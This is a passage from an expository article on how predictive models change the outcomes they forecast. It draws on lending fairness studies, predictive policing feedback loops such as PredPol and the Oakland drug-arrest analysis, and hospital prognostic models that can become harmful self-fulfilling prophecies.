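A loan that is profitable for the bank on average can also hurt the borrower if a default is worse for the borrower than assumed. The gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 are assumptions that nobody estimated from borrowers' later lives. If a default were six times as bad for borrowers as a repayment is good, a loan would help, on average, only those with more than an 86% chance of repaying. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment would still lend to people with an 80% to 86% chance, and those loans would hurt them on average.

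In this model, borrowers lose that protection if the bank maximizes accuracy instead of profit. A default and a wrongly refused loan each count as one mistake, so the most accurate rule is to lend to everyone who is more likely than not to repay. This is the same 50% cut-off that the lender with little to lose uses, and it approves people with a 50% to 67% chance of repaying, whose scores will fall on average.

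### How fairness rules fared

Liu and colleagues built the model mainly to test two fairness rules. *Demographic parity* requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. *Equal opportunity* requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Both rules are meant to protect a disadvantaged group, but either can raise, lower or leave unchanged the group's average score.

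Demographic parity does harm when it moves the bank too far along the outcome curve. Suppose the invented group above is a small minority, and the bank would lend to 80% of a much larger group. Parity then makes the bank lend to nearly 80% of the minority, since cutting loans to the majority would cost it more. The minority's average score falls by about 12 points. Equal opportunity can also cause too much lending. It can instead make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone, if the bank was already lending to a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's.

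The simulation used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003 for white and Black Americans, on a scale of 300 to 850. The data show how often people with each score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the following 18 to 24 months. Repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points, and defaulting lowered it by 150. When a default lost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity changed that average by about as much as profit-seeking did, and neither caused active harm. When a default lost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, no rule caused active harm. A profit-seeking bank in that position lends only to people with more than a 91% chance of repaying, so it turns down many people who would gain from a loan, and a fairness rule can extend loans to them.

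The size of the bank's loss on a default was therefore enough to determine whether demographic parity harmed the people it was meant to help. The risk of harm also depends on the bank's estimates. If the bank underestimates how often a disadvantaged group repays, it lends that group too little, and a rule that increases lending is less likely to raise it to a harmful level. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank with a good model of outcomes could instead maximize the group's score gain while limiting its own lost profit.

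### Better accuracy from worse borrowers

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, apply the same model to the lender's next round of loans. They ask whether giving fairness some weight could lower the lender's own loss once its earlier decisions have changed its applicants.

A bank can often benefit from a loan on which it expects a small loss, because the loan gives it a good chance of gaining a profitable customer. Suppose the bank gains 1 when a loan is repaid and loses 4 on a default. If it lends to someone with a 79% chance of repaying, it expects to lose 0.05. But if the borrower repays and their chance of repaying the next loan rises to 85%, the bank expects to gain 0.25 on that loan. If they default, the bank can refuse them next time.

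Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this for lenders that count only the loans they make, and simulate it with the 2003 scores. They measure unfairness by the refusal rate of the group that the bank refuses more often. When repaying raised a borrower's score by 75 points, every fairness weight below about 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was a poor choice, because some larger weight did at least as well on both the lender's later loss and the refusal rate, and better on one of them. At a weight of 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. The case for more lending was stronger when repayment raised scores by more. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Valdrighi and colleagues also subtracted 50 points from the score of everyone the bank refused, which makes a loan look better by comparison.

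The favorable result depends on a fairness rule that never makes the lender refuse more people in any group. A rule that only tries to close the gap between two groups can also do so by refusing more white applicants. In the simulation, the lender lost more on white applicants under this second kind of rule than it gained on Black applicants, and its total loss was lowest when fairness had no weight.

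If the lender is judged by accuracy, the result can be much worse. Consider someone with a 50% chance of repaying. The bank will be wrong about them half the time, whatever it decides. Suppose it lends, and a default would cut their chance of repaying the next loan to 20%, while repayment would leave it at 50%. After a default, the bank can refuse them and be wrong only 20% of the time. Averaged over both outcomes, the bank's error and the borrower's chance of repaying both fall from 50% to 35%. The bank's predictions improve because some borrowers have become more likely to default, which makes them easier to predict. This is the same harmful steering as in the invented default example, but it happens without a change in interest rates.

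Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with an extreme version of the model in which repayment never raises a score and default lowers it by 150 points. As they gave fairness more weight, the lender approved more people who were likely to default. Its later accuracy improved while Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell. A lender that used the same cut-off but counted only profit and loss on its loans saw no such improvement, because it earns nothing by refusing someone, however certain it is that the person would default. The fairness measure did not capture this decline in applicants' chance of repaying either, since it counted refusals and not what happened to people after they got a loan.

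### The cost of looking creditworthy

The discussion so far assumes that applicants do not react to the bank's rule. When they do, a higher bar increases the social burden. Milli and colleagues show that it also widens the gap in burden between two groups if creditworthy people in one group tend to have lower scores, or if improving a score costs that group more.

With the costs from the earlier example, raising the bar from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the burden from 0.21 to 0.57. For a group that has to spend twice as much on each improvement, the burden rises from 0.42 to 1.14, and the gap between the groups grows from 0.21 to 0.57. Because acceptance was worth 1 in that example, the average qualified member of the second group would have to spend more to be sure of acceptance than it is worth, and many of them would not try.

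Milli and colleagues also used the 2003 credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so creditworthy Black applicants generally needed to gain more points to reach a given cut-off. If each extra point is equally hard for everyone to gain, the difference in burden between the two groups grew with every increase in the cut-off. The size of the burden depends on how hard each point is assumed to be to gain, whereas the difference in scores comes directly from the data.

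A stable bar can burden applicants less than the most accurate one. Milli and colleagues study equilibria, where neither the bank nor any applicant would gain by changing their behavior if the other side kept theirs the same. These correspond closely to stable points. Every equilibrium bar is at or below the most accurate one, so none imposes a larger burden. But Jagadeesan and colleagues show that this result depends on every applicant gaming the score perfectly. If even a small random fraction of applicants never change their behavior, no bar is stable. Retraining then moves the bar back and forth between the level that would be right if nobody gamed the score and a higher one, so an applicant's chances depend partly on the year they apply.

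Precise gaming is probably not very common in lending. A score of 620 was a common cut-off for the best loan rates in 2003, but Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that scores from that year show no sign of bunching there. They also cite a field experiment in Kenya, in which people earned a reward if an app resembling those of phone lenders classified them as high earners. People who could see the formula mostly changed their behavior in the right direction, though by very uneven amounts, while those who couldn't see it often moved in the wrong direction. The social burden leaves out this wasted effort because it counts only the minimum effort a person would need to be accepted.

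### What happened when lenders approved people at random

A bank can't tell from its own records whether it is refusing people whom a loan would help. The applicants it refuses have no loan to repay or default on, so retraining its model on past loans will not reveal the mistake. The bank can find out by randomly approving some of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

*Expanding Credit Access* reports a trial in which a South African lender encouraged its loan officers to approve randomly chosen applicants whom it had narrowly rejected. The loans significantly benefited these borrowers across a wide range of economic and well-being outcomes. There was also some evidence that the loans made money for the lender. If so, at least some of these borrowers were outside the band between 67% and 80%, where the bank and the borrower have opposite interests, and the lender had misjudged its own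 interests in rejecting them.

*Profits and Social Impacts*, by Athey, Fava and colleagues, uses random loan approvals in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia to compare a lender's profit with the effect of its loans on household income and with its reach among disadvantaged groups. Two of the three lenders could have raised their average profit margin by 7 to 9 percentage points. So a real lender may be far from the profit-maximizing point on the outcome curve, and the theorem about active harm applies only to lenders at that point.

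The Nigerian trial measured borrowers' welfare more directly. The phone lender approved half of the new applicants regardless of credit score and applied its usual cut-off to the rest. About three months later, Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 1,618 people by phone. Automatic approval raised a measure of subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, a large effect for loans that initially averaged about $15. Most of the improvement came from lower scores on a depression questionnaire. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), reports the gain among people the lender would otherwise have refused. Larger loans made no difference to well-being, and the 2022 version rules out large short-term increases or decreases in income.

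These are the people the lender's model rated as the worst risks, and nearly a quarter of all borrowers in the sample defaulted at least once. A welfare measure based on credit scores would probably have counted many of these loans as harmful. Castellanos and colleagues note in a footnote that a high default rate may be the best outcome for welfare. A small loan in an emergency can help someone a lot even if they never repay it. But three months is too short to show the harm from a default. The Nigerian lender barred defaulters from borrowing again, which would later hurt anyone who had come to rely on its loans.

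Other evidence on phone loans is less encouraging. Blumenstock, Park and Robinson reviewed the studies of the loans' effects and found little sign of consistent benefits, although no study found a statistically significant harm. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* also concludes that the average customer gained nothing economically and felt modestly better, but it describes growing problems with debt stress, hidden prices, overcharging and abusive debt collection. Both findings can be true because a trial that compares averages can easily miss severe harm to a small share of borrowers. The outcome curve also shows only averages. A bank that lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying raises the average score by 52.5 points per loan, but one borrower in ten still loses 150 points.

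## Policing: forecasts checked against records they helped create

A bank knows which of its borrowers defaulted, even if its own interest rates caused some of the defaults, but a police department knows only about the offenses that residents report and the ones its officers discover. What officers discover depends on where they go, so a computer forecast that determines where they go also helps produce the records that people later use to check it.

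PredPol, once the most widely used forecasting software for US police, applies a model of earthquake aftershocks to crime. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that police tried in Los Angeles and in Kent, in the UK. The software divides a city into boxes 150 meters wide and calculates an expected rate of incidents for each box n at time t:

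λₙ(t) = μₙ + the sum of θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ)) over past incidents in the box

μₙ is the box's long-run rate. An incident at time tᵢ adds θω to the rate, and this increase decays at rate ω. Officers get a map of the 20 boxes with the highest rates. The formula includes only recorded crimes, so PredPol forecasts where people will report or discover incidents, which may not be where crime happens, as Ensign, Friedler and colleagues point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

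Suppose c crimes happen in an area and the police record a share q of them, so the records contain y = qc incidents. Patrols can lower c by deterring people, and they can raise q by putting officers close enough to notice more. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) lists these as different kinds of feedback loop, one that changes the outcome and one that changes the data a model later learns from. Both fit the definition of a distribution map, and performative risk does not distinguish between them because it depends only on y. A policing forecast can therefore be stable and have a low loss on the records while being wrong about crime, whereas a lending forecast with a low loss was at least right about defaults.

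### Patrols drawn from an urn

Ensign and colleagues model the problem with one officer, two areas and an urn of colored balls, one color for each area.

1. Each day the department draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the area of that color.
2. The ball goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color.

The share of each color represents the department's estimate of how crime divides between the areas. The model assumes, in the department's favor, that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go.

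If the two areas have equal crime rates, each area's long-run share of patrols is random, and the odds depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each color, every split between the areas is equally likely. The department could end up sending 90% of its patrols to one of two identical areas, and its crime records would match that split. If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. With rates of 10% and 11%, the second area should get 52.4% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets 100%.

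To see how this happens in a simplified case, suppose a police department divides 1,000 patrols a year between two areas, North and South, starting with an even split. Each year it forecasts that South's share of recorded incidents will be the same as last year, and it sends South that share of the patrols. A patrol records an incident 10% of the time in North and 11% of the time in South.

| Year | Forecast, and patrols sent to South | South's share of records | Error on the records | Error on true crime |
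|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 52.4% | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 52.4% | 54.8% | 2.4 points | 0 |
| 3 | 54.8% | 57.1% | 2.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 70.2% | 72.2% | 2.0 points | 17.8 points |
| 24 | 90.0% | 90.8% | 0.8 points | 37.6 points |

In year 2 the forecast is exactly right about crime, but the department can't tell. The extra patrols in South produce extra records there, so the department moves even more patrols to South the next year. By year 24 the forecast fits the records more closely than in any earlier year, even though it has never been further from the actual pattern of crime. Retraining ends at the stable point where South gets every patrol. The forecast then matches the records perfectly, while nearly half the crime happens in an area that no officer visits.

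"Runaway" describes where this process ends, which may take a long time to reach. In this example, South's share takes more than 20 years to reach 90%. The urn is far slower because it keeps every old incident. Ignoring luck, an urn that starts with one ball of each color would need about 35 billion recorded incidents to reach the same share. The process is faster when crime differs more between areas, when old records are discarded sooner, or when officers are sent only to the highest-ranked places, as PredPol's maps encourage. If the department sent everyone to the area with the most records, North would have no patrols by year 2.

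Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with drug crime estimates for two Oakland neighborhoods, giving each ball a 1% chance of removal per round to imitate a limited memory. One neighborhood had 56.7% of the estimated drug crime in the two, but its share of the patrols rose to 100% in 1,000 simulated days.

Their correction discards some discoveries. If 90% of patrols go to one area, about 90% of discoveries will come from it even when crime is equal, so the department would ignore each discovery there with 90% probability and each discovery in the other area with 10% probability. In year 10 of the example, 702 patrols in South record about 77 incidents and 298 in North record about 30. The department would keep 29.8% of South's incidents and 70.2% of North's, or about 23 and 21, which puts South's share back at 52.4%. Because the correction only filters the data, a department could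 use it without changing the software. In simulations with PredPol, the corrected forecasts were noisy but stayed around the right split.

The correction needs some patrols in every area, since there is nothing to reweight in an area that officers never patrol. It also assumes that patrols notice the same share of nearby crime in North and South. If officers in South write up offenses that officers in North let pass, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime in South.

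### Drug records in Oakland

To test whether real police records have this kind of bias, researchers need a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, built one for drug crime in Oakland, California. They combined a 2011 national survey of drug use with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a city grid.

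Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but the police's drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in neighborhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups.

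Lum and Isaac then added feedback to the simulation. They assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra incidents into the next day's forecast. The predicted gap between targeted and other places grew larger than it had been with the original records alone. No officer ever acted on these forecasts.

Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home and that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. HRDAG, the human rights data group where Lum worked, replied to the first objection in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. Street dealing could still explain part of the concentration, though probably not a 200-fold difference. As for the second objection, Lum and Isaac chose drugs because an independent survey of drug use existed.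 That choice also favors their conclusion, because drug possession has no victim to call the police and the records therefore depend heavily on where officers look.

### When victims make the reports

Burglary and car theft are different because most records begin with a call from the victim. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, argue that any feedback for these crimes sends police toward places where residents are asking for help.

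The urn model supports them more than its title suggests. Suppose reports and discoveries count equally, and residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. South then adds 0.11 for reports and 0.11s for discoveries, where s is its share of patrols, while North adds 0.10 and 0.10(1 − s). The split settles where

s = 0.11(1 + s) / [0.11(1 + s) + 0.10(2 − s)]

which gives s = 53.6%. Without reports South ended up with every patrol, and with them it gets about one percentage point too many. For the two Oakland neighborhoods, the same calculation gives 59.9% instead of the correct 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues are right that reports don't remove the feedback entirely, but under these assumptions what remains is small.

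However, residents don't all report crime at the same rate. If two areas have equal crime and victims report 60% of it in one and 30% in the other, the first will appear to have twice as much, even if police patrol neither. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, based on victimization and reporting rates in Bogotá. The forecasts contained too few hot spots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the true amount of crime. This harms victims in those districts, who get less protection because their neighbors are less likely to report crime.

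### What field trials found

Mohler and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with human crime analysts. In Kent, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% of the targeted crimes in one division and 6.8% in another, while the analyst's boxes contained 6.8% and 4.0%. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% and the analyst's 2.1%. Officers did not have the tested boxes on those days, so the crime records that matched the forecasts could not have come from patrols sent to those boxes.

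On days when officers in Southwest did patrol the algorithm's boxes, its hit rate fell from 4.7% (46 of 986 crimes) to 3.9% (38 of 981). If the patrols had mainly generated new records, the rate should have risen. The fall is consistent with the patrols preventing some crimes, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

Whether the better forecasts prevented more crime is also uncertain. Across three Los Angeles divisions, patrols guided by the algorithm cut crime by 7.4% at average patrol times, while patrols guided by analysts cut it by 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, presents the 7.4% as a significant improvement over the analysts. But Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the trial, write that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded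 PredPol, so they had a financial reason to report a larger advantage.

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to test for biased arrests. They found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when officers used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts'. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. But inside the boxes, officers made about twice as many arrests on those days. The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% in the algorithm's boxes and 14.9% in the analysts'.

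The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm didn't make arrests more skewed during those months. It can't show whether arrests were already biased under both methods, and it leaves out stops and searches that didn't end in an arrest. It also couldn't detect a feedback loop that builds up over years, because the two kinds of map alternated at random from day to day.

Other trials suggest that much depends on what officers do with a forecast. In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to different responses. In districts that sent a marked police car to the predicted areas, property crime in those areas was 31% lower than expected. Neither sending unmarked cars nor only telling officers about the forecast made a meaningful difference. The areas were so small and had so few crimes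 that the trial had little statistical power. A randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, an evidence review by the R Street Institute, a think tank.

A department that gives up forecasting software will probably still use its records to plan patrols. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with simpler hot-spot maps in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, in which each officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of noticing each crime. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and White neighborhoods. But its bias grew faster, so the ranking might reverse over a longer period. In some settings the loop sent more officers to White neighborhoods, the opposite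 of the Oakland result. But the simulation treats Baltimore's police records as the true pattern of crime, so it measures only the bias the loop adds to any already in the records.

### Checks on systems in use

Independent checks of real forecasts are rare. The Markup (2021), a news organization that analyzed PredPol's predictions, attributes this to companies not releasing their raw data. The R Street Institute cites a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 forecasts by PredPol (later renamed Geolitica) for Plainfield, New Jersey, which found that almost none matched a reported crime.

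That result may not be much worse than the one in Los Angeles. The algorithm in Southwest selected 40 boxes a day, or 4,680 over 117 days of testing, and 46 targeted crimes occurred in them. At most 1% of its boxes therefore contained a targeted crime, even though it did twice as well as the analyst. A low hit rate also doesn't show that the forecasts were bad, because patrols may have prevented the crimes.

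Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to tell whether it reduced crime. Kent Police had already canceled its contract for a similar reason, although the algorithm had been more accurate than the force's own analyst. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, records that Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in 2020 and Oakland did so in January 2021. SoundThinking has since taken over the clients of Geolitica, as PredPol was later renamed, and now includes forecasting in a wider set of police products.

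Police have also continued to make forecasts about individuals. Wilding and Burgess published performance data for 13 models built by Avon and Somerset Police in England in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* (2026). Fewer than one in ten people flagged by a burglary model went on to offend, though the force told Wilding and Burgess it never deployed that model. By June 2023, Bristol's city council had stopped using two other models, which were meant to identify children at risk of exploitation. Staff had complained that recent victims of sexual offenses scored lower than burglars, and reviewers couldn't find the source code.

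British police are nevertheless expanding their use of AI. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) reports that a mapping project found forces in England and Wales using more than 70 AI tools. The UK's police chiefs promise central testing and a public registry in their announcement *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (NPCC). Testing will help less if it compares forecasts only with the force's own records.

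### The same errors with different consequences

Police forecasts affect people with different interests. Potential victims want officers nearby when a crime is likely. Residents of a targeted area may benefit from that protection, but they also face more stops, searches and arrests. People whom a model wrongly flags as likely offenders are harmed by the mistake and usually never learn why.

A single error score is not enough to weigh these interests against each other. According to 2025 audit data, the model in Avon and Somerset's Offender Management App identified one in three of the people who went on to offend, and one in four of those it flagged did not offend. At those rates, for every 300 people who offend, it would flag about 133 people, 33 of them wrongly, and miss 200 offenders. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people it flags.

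In Pasco County, Florida, sheriff's deputies repeatedly visited people on such a list, often at night, and former deputies said the aim was to make them move away or sue. The sheriff's office admitted in a 2024 settlement that it had violated residents' constitutional rights, and it ended the program. Focused deterrence programs instead warn high-risk people directly and offer them social services, and the R Street Institute notes that most evaluations of these programs found less violence. Both approaches could start from the same list, with the same error rate, but they would affect the 33 people wrongly flagged very differently.

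Police attention can also change the evidence about people on a list. Chicago scored residents on their risk of being involved in violence, as a shooter or a victim. An evaluation of the first version found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. If a department counted those arrests as successful predictions, the list would look more accurate even though it had not protected the people on it. Traffic stops raise a similar problem. According to a 404 Media investigation that Techdirt's *Predictive policing* page relayed in September 2026, US Border Patrol units analyze people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Searches can confirm suspicions only about the drivers officers choose to stop.

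Even an accurate crime forecast would not determine where officers should go. Ensign and colleagues aim to give each area a share of police equal to its share of crime. They justify this goal by imagining a department with just enough officers to stop every crime. A department with fewer officers might prevent more harm by concentrating them where patrols deter the most violence, or where residents most want patrols.

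Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling, putting into service or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling that person or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The rule is therefore narrower than the R Street Institute's description of it as a ban on predicting criminal behavior by profiling people. It applies only to risk assessments of people, so it does not cover forecasts of places, such as PredPol's.

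## Hospitals and schools: when successful help makes a forecast wrong

Hospitals have better outcome records than police departments, because a hospital can usually find out whether a patient survived. But survival also depends on treatment, which doctors may choose based on a forecast. If they treat the patients with the worst forecasts and the treatment works, fewer patients die than the model predicted, and the model looks less accurate. If they withhold treatment because a forecast is bad, the forecast may look right because patients died who would have lived with treatment.

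The usual checks can miss that harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and treats only the patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they get worse forecasts. But their tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the people it could have helped.

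### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it gives everyone radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. The treatment makes no difference to survival in the slow group but adds 20 percentage points in the fast group. A model fitted to these records forecasts 60% and 40%. The hospital then treats only patients with a forecast above 50%, so survival in the fast group falls to 20%.

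| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow group survives | Fast group survives | AUC | Loss after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Only the slow group | 60% | 20% | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Only the fast group | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Twenty more patients die under the new rule, but the AUC rises because the forecasts more clearly separate patients who survive from those who die. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the slow group makes up 60 of the 100 survivors and 40 of the 100 deaths. Under the new rule, it makes up 60 of the 80 survivors and 40 of the 120 deaths.

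When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the forecast for the fast group drops to 20%. The hospital withholds radiotherapy again, 20% survive again, and the forecast is calibrated. This is the only stable point, because a forecast above 50% would lead to treatment and 40% survival, and retraining would then lower the forecast to 40%. It is also the performative optimum for squared loss, meaning it has the lowest error once the forecast's effect on survival is counted, because 20% survival is easier to predict than 40%.

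The best rule for patients is to treat only the fast group. As many people survive as when everyone gets radiotherapy, and 100 patients avoid the side effects of a treatment that would not help them. To find this rule, the hospital would have to choose patients by how much the treatment helps them instead of by how long they are likely to live.

### What a rise in the AUC can mean

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give "self-fulfilling" a narrower meaning than usual. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC doesn't fall once doctors use it:

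AUC after use ≥ AUC before use

They call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the earlier treatment policy. Their proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which doctors treat anyone whose forecast exceeds a threshold. It makes four assumptions:

- Doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.
- They now treat exactly one of the two groups.
- Each group's share of the patients stays the same.
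- Neither outcome is certain in either group.

Suppose doctors start giving a treatment only to the group with the better forecast, and the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival. If they used to treat everyone, the group with the worse forecast loses a helpful treatment and does worse. If they used to treat no one, the group with the better forecast gains a helpful treatment and does better. The gap in survival widens in both cases, so the AUC rises, even though the change harms patients in the first case and helps them in the second.

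The meaning of a change in the AUC therefore depends on whom doctors treat and on what they did before:

| Patients treated under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good forecast | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good forecast | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
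| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The table doesn't include the model's AUC on past patients, and a model with a high AUC can still be harmful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran simulations limited to treatments that help on average and, without assuming extreme treatment effects, found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. They offer the table for reviewing a model that a hospital adopted without proper testing, and they don't recommend it for judging new models. They also note that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mostly on predictive performance.

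The last row of the table describes many preventive treatments. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack, half have a 20% risk, and none have been treated. The clinic then starts giving everyone with a forecast above 30% a drug that halves their risk. Both groups now have a 20% risk. The forecast's AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50, which is no better than chance, although the clinic has prevented half the heart attacks in the high-risk group.

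Retraining would then undo the benefit. The new model forecasts 20% for everyone, so the clinic stops giving the drug, and the risk in the high-risk group returns to 40%. The next model brings the drug back. No stable point exists, and patients' treatment depends on which version of the model the clinic is using.

Even without retraining, a hospital might abandon a useful model because it seems to have become inaccurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A model predicts that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk. Fybish and Susnjak note that people may lose trust in a model for this reason.

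### What calibration reveals

The first radiotherapy model doesn't stay calibrated, because it forecasts 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting this happens whenever using a calibrated model changes the outcome it predicts. A calibrated model's forecasts equal the survival rates under the old policy. If the model stays calibrated, its forecasts also equal the survival rates under the new policy, so the two sets of rates are the same. This means that either no group's treatment changed, or it changed only for groups whose survival the treatment doesn't affect.

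They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after use is useless for treatment decisions. This is slightly overstated, because the theorem covers only the predicted outcome. If the hospital withdrew radiotherapy from the slow group alone, survival would stay at 60% and 40% and the model would remain calibrated. But the hospital would have spared 100 patients the side effects, which was its original aim.

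The proof also relies on no two groups having the same forecast. Suppose equal numbers of men and women have a 50% chance of recovery, and a treatment raises it to 60% for the men and lowers it to 40% for the women. If the model forecasts 50% for all of them and doctors treat them all, half still recover. The model remains calibrated even though its use changed every patient's chances. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave patient features with more than two values to future work, along with earlier treatment policies that already varied from patient to patient, as most hospitals' policies surely do.

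After retraining, a calibration check no longer reveals the harm. Once the forecast for the fast group is 20%, the hospital's policy stops changing and the model stays calibrated. To notice the lost lives, the hospital would have to compare current survival with the first model's forecasts, and even then other changes in care might explain the difference.

### Life support after cardiac arrest

The radiotherapy hospital is hypothetical, but doctors do withhold treatment because of forecasts of a poor outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with poor prospects a treatment doctors expect to be futile. The evidence is more detailed for people who remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Many die after doctors and families stop life support because they expect a poor recovery. These forecasts usually come from doctors' examinations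 and tests rather than a machine learning model, but they can affect outcomes in the same way.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 cardiac arrest patients at one US center. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left the hospital, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome. The other 1,431 died after life support was withdrawn, or died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, to which earlier limits on treatment may have contributed. Nobody knows how many of them could have recovered. The recovery rate for the whole group would be 26% if none could have, and 86% if all could have.

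Three or four experts from a panel of 38 reviewed each of these deaths. In 64% of the cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had a 1% or better chance of recovery with continued life support. Elmer and colleagues conclude that experts saw recovery potential in most of these patients, but that count includes patients to whom only one expert gave a chance as small as 1%. All the experts on a case put the chance at 1% or better in only 16% of cases, and at 10% or better in only 18 of the 1,431. The true chances could be higher than these estimates, because the experts had built up their own experience without seeing what happens when life support continues, and they knew that the patients had died.

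Better evidence comes from patients whose life support continued. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people in Germany who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest. The study left out anyone whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. A third had a good outcome a year later. The researchers counted bad signs, such as missing eye reflexes or a severely abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity).

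- In the first week, 18 patients had one bad sign, and 5 of them later did well.
- In the first week, 15 patients had two or more bad signs, and 1 of them did well.
- By the end of the second week, 16 patients had two or more bad signs, and none of them did well.

So two or more bad signs in the second week seem to be a sound basis for a forecast, while a single early sign is not. Sixteen patients are too few to settle this alone. If one in ten such patients could recover, a group of 16 would still contain no recoveries about 19% of the time. But earlier studies in South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal had little or no effect on the results, also found no false alarms when two guideline tests agreed. Goetze and colleagues also checked 39 patients they had excluded because of early withdrawal. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly despite continued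 care, which makes it less likely that doctors had given up on many who could have recovered.

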